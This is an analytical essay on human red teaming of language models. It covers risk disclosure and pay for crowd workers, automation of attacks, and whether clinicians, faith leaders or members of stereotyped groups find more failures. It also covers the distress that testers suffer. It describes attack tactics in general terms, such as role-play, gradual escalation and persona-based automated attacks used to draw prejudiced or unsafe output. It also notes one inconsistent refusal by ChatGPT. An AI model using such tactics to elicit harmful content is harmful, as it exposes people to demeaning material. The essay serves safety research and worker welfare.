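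The designers had no common standard for disclosing risk. Some named the type of content and its possible effects, while others mentioned only "sensitive" material or thought an ordinary task description was enough. The designers mostly guessed how much workers could tolerate. One assumed that crowd workers had already seen such content online. Another learned otherwise when a worker reported that the task had given him PTSD. Some companies had guidelines, but one designer said there would be no consequences for ignoring them.

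Many designers worried that warnings would damage their data by putting people off or influencing their responses. Others had seen inadequate warnings damage the data, though neither group had tested its view. One designer received short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, and suspected that the workers were avoiding painful memories.

Designers also learn little from workers who leave. One designer told workers they could quit at any time without a penalty, although those who quit would lose their pay. Another pointed out that the platform showed its feedback form only to people who finished. The workers most upset by a task were therefore the least likely to tell the designer so.

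In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) consulted 29 people about the problem: 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three platform representatives. They met each person separately, for about an hour, so that workers could speak freely. Participants described their experience, proposed improvements and commented on mock-ups of warnings and filters.

Workers generally wanted specific warnings, but they disagreed about filters that would hide sensitive tasks. Some preferred to decide case by case because a filter could leave them with less work. One task designer feared that most workers would turn on such a filter, leaving studies short of participants. A platform representative suggested stating the odds of seeing a given type of harmful content, such as 1 in 100, which might reassure people as well as warn them.

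A warning at the start isn't enough, because people don't always know their limits. One worker saw a violent fight in a task before realizing that they never wanted to see anyone injured. Another found part of a task very stressful but felt there was "no option than to complete it". Several workers wanted partial pay for those who stop early, and at least one task designer agreed, saying the unfinished work would still be useful. This seems the most practical proposal in either study, because workers could stop without losing all their pay.

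One worker earned $12.50 an hour for this kind of work, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. Some designers, however, feared that a premium would tempt vulnerable people to ignore the warnings, and one suggested not advertising it. But hiding the pay would deprive workers of information they need to choose. Paying more and letting people leave with partial pay would address this worry more fairly.

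Both studies recorded opinions about disclosure but didn't measure whether it reduces distress. Research on social media suggests that some warnings can increase anxiety beforehand, especially in people with a history of trauma. Disclosure is also harder in red teaming because a designer can't preview a conversation the worker hasn't had yet. The designer can still name the topic, the type of persona and the worst responses that earlier testers received.

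### What automation leaves for people

Software can now write attacks, send them to a model and score the responses, which could greatly reduce people's exposure to harmful content. In 2023, two of the content workers in *AURA* said that several automated methods didn't apply to red teaming generative AI. In April 2025, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* reported that automated attempts succeeded more often than manual ones on most of the challenges it compared, though people sometimes did better on challenges that called for creative reasoning.

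It is harder to establish how much of the work companies have automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a hybrid in which software provides speed and scale while people provide strategic oversight. One practitioner told Ren and colleagues that human experts must supply the first examples and principles in any field where no data exists. People who do this still have to imagine the harm themselves.

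Pendse and colleagues fear that the work left to people after automation will be worse than today's. Automated tools are weakest on material that is rare in their training data, so people may have to handle the most extreme and unfamiliar content. They have no measurements to support this prediction.

By their own ratings, Anthropic's crowd workers succeeded in only about 35% of their attacks. If software ran the attacks and passed on only the successful ones, a person who read the same number of conversations would see nearly three times as much harmful material, but would no longer have to play the attacker. They might still be better off if acting out harm is the most damaging part of the job. But if viewing it is more damaging, they would be worse off unless their employer cut their hours or had them check only a sample.

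Employers may instead use the time saved to test more products. In a 2025 article on automation, Zhang and colleagues describe how moderation software can add to moderators' work by flagging harmless posts that they then have to review. The researchers would prefer tools designed around the worker, such as software that turns realistic images into drawings, or training material that gradually becomes more severe. Software could also generate variations on an expert's prompt, so that the expert has to imagine a disturbing scenario only once.

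## Expertise and diversity: people testing AI for prejudice against their own group

Many researchers argue that people who know a field, or who belong to a group that a model might demean, find failures that other testers miss. If so, a developer can't make up for a narrow team by hiring more people with the same backgrounds. The argument covers three kinds of expertise. Technical skill means knowing how models respond to different approaches and how to get past a refusal. Domain knowledge is what a doctor knows about drug doses or an imam about Islamic law. Lived experience is what someone learns from facing discrimination or having a disability, for example.

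A red teamer might be much better than average at judging a model's responses but no better at drawing them out, so it matters which skill a study measured.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, none of whom had worked with experts outside computer science when red teaming language models. A few had worked with such experts on other projects, and one thought scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be natural partners.

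### Clinicians and medical errors

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals for *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*. The participants wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical situations, and the researchers ran each prompt through four versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. About 20% of the 1,504 responses were inappropriate, meaning unsafe, inaccurate, biased or careless with private information. The rate was highest for GPT-3.5, at 26%, and lowest for GPT-4, at 16.5%. But for 81 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate response and at least one newer version did not.

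Many of the errors would have been hard to spot without medical training. In one case, the model ruled out a type of heart attack because a heart tracing looked normal, and a reviewer pointed out that the signs can appear on a later tracing. In another, it cited three real papers for its advice on pain, but none of them backed the advice. Six medical students made the final judgments. Two reviewed each response, and a third settled disagreements.

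The study shows that medical knowledge helps people recognize medical errors, but it can't show that clinicians draw out more of them than engineers do, because every table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. Chang and colleagues observed that the clinicians contributed ethically difficult cases while the technical participants suggested ways to push the model. That combination sounds useful, but there was no table of engineers alone to compare it with. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a workshop with the same limitation, in which 46 participants worked in 12 groups, each with a clinical expert.

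Experts also disagree. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an automated test of how safely chatbots handle conversations about mental health. Fifteen licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations, with at least three rating each one. Clinicians rating the same conversation disagreed 57% of the time. They had received little training in the rating scheme, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Even so, if a company hires only one clinician, the judgments it gets will partly reflect that clinician's personal opinion.

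### Matching testers to the targeted group

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of lived experience more directly. In January 2024, a team from Google DeepMind and Google had 225 people in the United States hold 8,360 conversations with one of Google's models. Software generated the instructions for each conversation, including which rule to try to make the model break and how aggressive to be. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half.

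Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their reasoning. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and added a third rating. The researchers normally chose raters from the targeted group but also collected some ratings from outsiders for comparison.

Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. Outsiders said so in 30% of cases according to the paper's text, but in 38% or 39% according to its tables. The figures in the tables are much closer to the separate results for each rule. For hate speech, members saw a violation in 50% of cases and outsiders in about 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

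Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and they more often excused a response that carried a disclaimer.

These are differences in judgment, and they don't mean that group members found more failures. If two people read the same 100 conversations and one marks 45 as violations while the other marks 39, the first may have recognized six real harms that the second missed, or may just have a lower threshold. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight ways of scoring harmfulness on identical responses and finds that the choice of scorer and cutoff can change the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looks safer.

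Evidence that members of the targeted group find more failures would have to show that their attacks work more often or expose different problems. Weidinger and colleagues found that members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%. When violations of any rule were counted, the rates were 41% for members and 35% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant.

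The best available comparison suggests that lived experience changes how people judge responses, but there is no clear sign that it makes their attacks more successful. I think the question is still open.

The tight instructions may have left members little room to use what they knew. The success rate also measures only how often testers found failures, not whether the two groups found the same ones.

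### A 45-minute session in South Korea

South Korean employers often favor graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul, and many people assume that those who studied elsewhere are less able. *Jibangdae* is a derogatory word for a regional university. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of these universities to make chatbots express this prejudice.

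The researchers advertised on two online forums, warning that the content might be offensive, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants described their experiences of the stereotype and filled in a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. The researchers excluded the seven who reported signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep, and told them where to find counseling. The results therefore describe people the researchers judged to be at lower risk.

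Each participant received $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes. That is $15 to $19 an hour, about what Anthropic's crowd workers earned in 2022 if they finished two tasks an hour. Participants would get the full amount even if they stopped early, and one asked to end the task ten minutes early. The session began with a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red teaming, followed by the 45-minute task, a short guided meditation, an interview and a debriefing. Researchers trained in counseling psychology watched for distress.

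The participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Their success rate of 63% is well above the 35% that Anthropic's workers reported, but the models, subject and instructions were different, and Kim's team also gave participants optional templates for their attacks.

Many participants drew on their own lives. A private tutor built a scenario around how parents in competitive neighborhoods might talk about a tutor from a regional university. Others used their discomfort as a guide, pressing further when a response felt like an insult they had heard before. One said that people who haven't experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions". No outsiders took part, so the study can't show whether she is right.

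### How large the psychological changes were

Participants answered questionnaires just before and just after the task. The measures included stigma consciousness, which is how much people expect others to judge them by a stereotype, and collective self-esteem, which is how much they value their group and think others value it.

Kim and colleagues report the size of each change as Cohen's d, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, a measure of how widely they varied between people. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1.08 would mean that about 17 of the 20 people became more distressed, but it doesn't show how many points their distress rose.

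These values shouldn't be compared directly with a d based on the standard deviation of people's scores. For example, if participants' distress scores before and after correlated at 0.8, the same change would give a d of about 0.68 on that basis.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the task had no effect on average. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. But with six independent measures and no real effects, there is a 26% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

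| Measure | Change | Cohen's d | p | p corrected for six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Up | 1.08 | below 0.001 | below 0.006 |
| Negative affect (unpleasant feelings) | Up | 1.00 | below 0.001 | below 0.006 |
| Stigma consciousness | Up | 0.71 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Collective self-esteem | Down | 0.47 | 0.049 | 0.29 |
| Individual self-esteem | Not significant | 0.27 | 0.241 | 1 |
| Positive affect (pleasant feelings) | Not significant | 0.08 | 0.708 | 1 |

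The increases in distress, negative affect and stigma consciousness remain statistically significant after the correction. The fall in collective self-esteem does not, even with Holm's less strict method, which gives an adjusted p-value of 0.15. The fall may still be real, but it is too uncertain to conclude that red teaming damaged participants' view of their group.

Kim's study could easily have missed a modest fall in individual self-esteem, because a study of 20 people has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the effect size (d) is about 0.66 or more. Kim's team describe self-esteem as stable and suggest that participants protected themselves by seeing their pain as a contribution to others, but that explanation is needed only if self-esteem did not fall.

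### Distress and empowerment in the same people

Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough that they recommended follow-up support. These reactions included a pounding heart, shame, exhaustion and a feeling that one's future might not turn out well. One of the five had said at the start that the stereotype didn't make him uncomfortable at all, so asking people how sensitive they are may not be enough to protect them.

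Participants also found the chatbots' prejudice hard to dismiss. Because the model had learned from so many people, one said, "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me." Some began to wonder whether other people secretly thought the same things. Refusals could be comforting because they suggested that the training data contained supportive views too.

Fourteen participants said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Many said they had learned how easily a chatbot can be led, and several felt they were helping to protect people like themselves. One woman, among the five participants with worrying reactions, said the responses had hurt her but that she was also proud of succeeding.

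The volunteers described feeling empowered when they spoke to the researchers straight after a session that had presented red teaming as a way to make AI safer. Some of them probably wanted to be encouraging. The interviews show that people can find this work meaningful, but are weaker evidence that it gives them lasting confidence or influence.

The cause of the distress is also uncertain because there was no control group. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and 45 minutes of any difficult, frustrating task might have put them in a worse mood. They might also have been just as upset if they had only read the same responses. A better study would randomly assign people to attack a model over prejudice against their own group, attack it over prejudice against another group, or read finished conversations. Comparing these conditions would also help test whether acting out harm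 is worse than viewing it.

Kim and colleagues also did not measure anyone's distress again days or weeks later. They offered information on free counseling for a week, and nobody reported lasting distress, but people may not report it unless asked. They acknowledge that the study had no control group or follow-up, and warn that repeated sessions could have far more serious effects. That fear is reasonable, but people might instead get used to the work, and a single session can't show which is more likely.

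### Eleven faith leaders

Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, looked for testers with knowledge that companies rarely recruit for. They invited four Christian, four Jewish and three Muslim leaders from the Seattle area to spend a day at Microsoft Research testing ChatGPT, running GPT-5. The group tried 738 prompts across 126 scenarios. The organizers provided meals but didn't pay the participants, partly because many faith leaders can't accept payment.

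The leaders needed little technical training. After a short introduction, they came up with several tactics that professional red teamers use, such as role-play and gradual escalation. They also objected to the organizers dividing users into benign and malicious, because the people they counsel often have mixed motives. Some of their scenarios came from painful experiences, such as a shooting that one leader's congregation had survived.

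Overall, they found the responses "better than expected". But many of their concerns were about communities as well as individual users. They worried that an abusive husband could use an invented religious ruling to control his wife, or that someone in crisis might rely on a chatbot and withdraw from their congregation. They also noticed that ChatGPT treated similar requests differently, offering prayer to a priest who asked for it but refusing a rabbi.

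Lutz and Weyl then turned the workshop's scenarios into 671 prompts and ran them through an older model, GPT-4o. A standard Microsoft filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm flagged only 13% of the responses. Many prompts were ordinary questions about theology or history, so the filter didn't necessarily miss harm in the other 87%. It did not flag an exchange about running up credit card debt to prepare for the end of the world, but it flagged a response about a mourning ritual, even though one of the leaders considered the response fairly balanced.

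The researchers also wrote four measures based on the leaders' concerns. By one of them, only 23% of responses directed the user to any human help. This is good evidence that the leaders had noticed something the filter wasn't built to detect. It doesn't show that only faith leaders could have noticed it, because no other group tested the same model.

### Who should do the attacking?

Supporters of more diverse red teams make two arguments. One is that more varied testers will uncover more kinds of harm. The other is that people should have a say in what counts as demeaning to them, even if outsiders would find just as many failures. Weidinger and colleagues make both arguments, and their results support the second better, since group members and outsiders judged hate speech differently but were equally good at attacking the model.

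The main objection is that a company may ask marginalized people to relive their mistreatment and then use it as test material. Pendse and colleagues argue that good testing can cause its own mental health harms because it draws on a person's identity and experience. In the Korean study, a man whose attacks kept failing felt ashamed of repeatedly prompting ChatGPT to agree that he was inferior. Another participant felt guilty about using other people's experiences of discrimination as if they were her own. Kim's team ask who benefits from inclusion, and worry that companies will use participants' insights without protecting or recognizing the people who provide them.

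Outsiders can report harms, but the developer decides what to fix. Other researchers have described this limit, which Lutz and Weyl call the "participatory ceiling". They try to get around it with an audit that costs less than $30 and that a community could run without a company's permission. They concede that they, not the faith leaders, wrote the audit's measures.

*DisaBench* (2026) gave participants more control over the definition of harm. Red teaming practitioners and people with disabilities tested models together, and more than 100 people with disabilities took part in five workshops. The project kept a category of harm only if it appeared in models' responses and was meaningful to the people affected.

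Another option is to simulate people with software. In an earlier paper on *PersonaTeaming*, software wrote attacks from the viewpoint of invented experts and everyday users. Expert personas made the attacks more successful, while user personas on their own made them more varied but less successful. The paper acknowledges that such personas are far from lived experience and can be stereotypical. The later *PersonaTeaming* study warns that testers may start to treat marginalized identities as convenient tools for attack. It recommends basing personas on a person's situation and motives, which also affected the success of attacks more than demographic labels did.

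A developer could instead let outsiders write most of the attacks and pay members of the targeted group to define the harms and judge the responses. This would use members' knowledge where the evidence for its value is strongest, and they would not have to invent insults against themselves. They would still see the insults, and the testing might miss attacks that only they would think of. It would also exclude people like the fourteen Koreans who wanted more time. The fairest arrangement is probably to let members choose either job, with full pay if they stop early.
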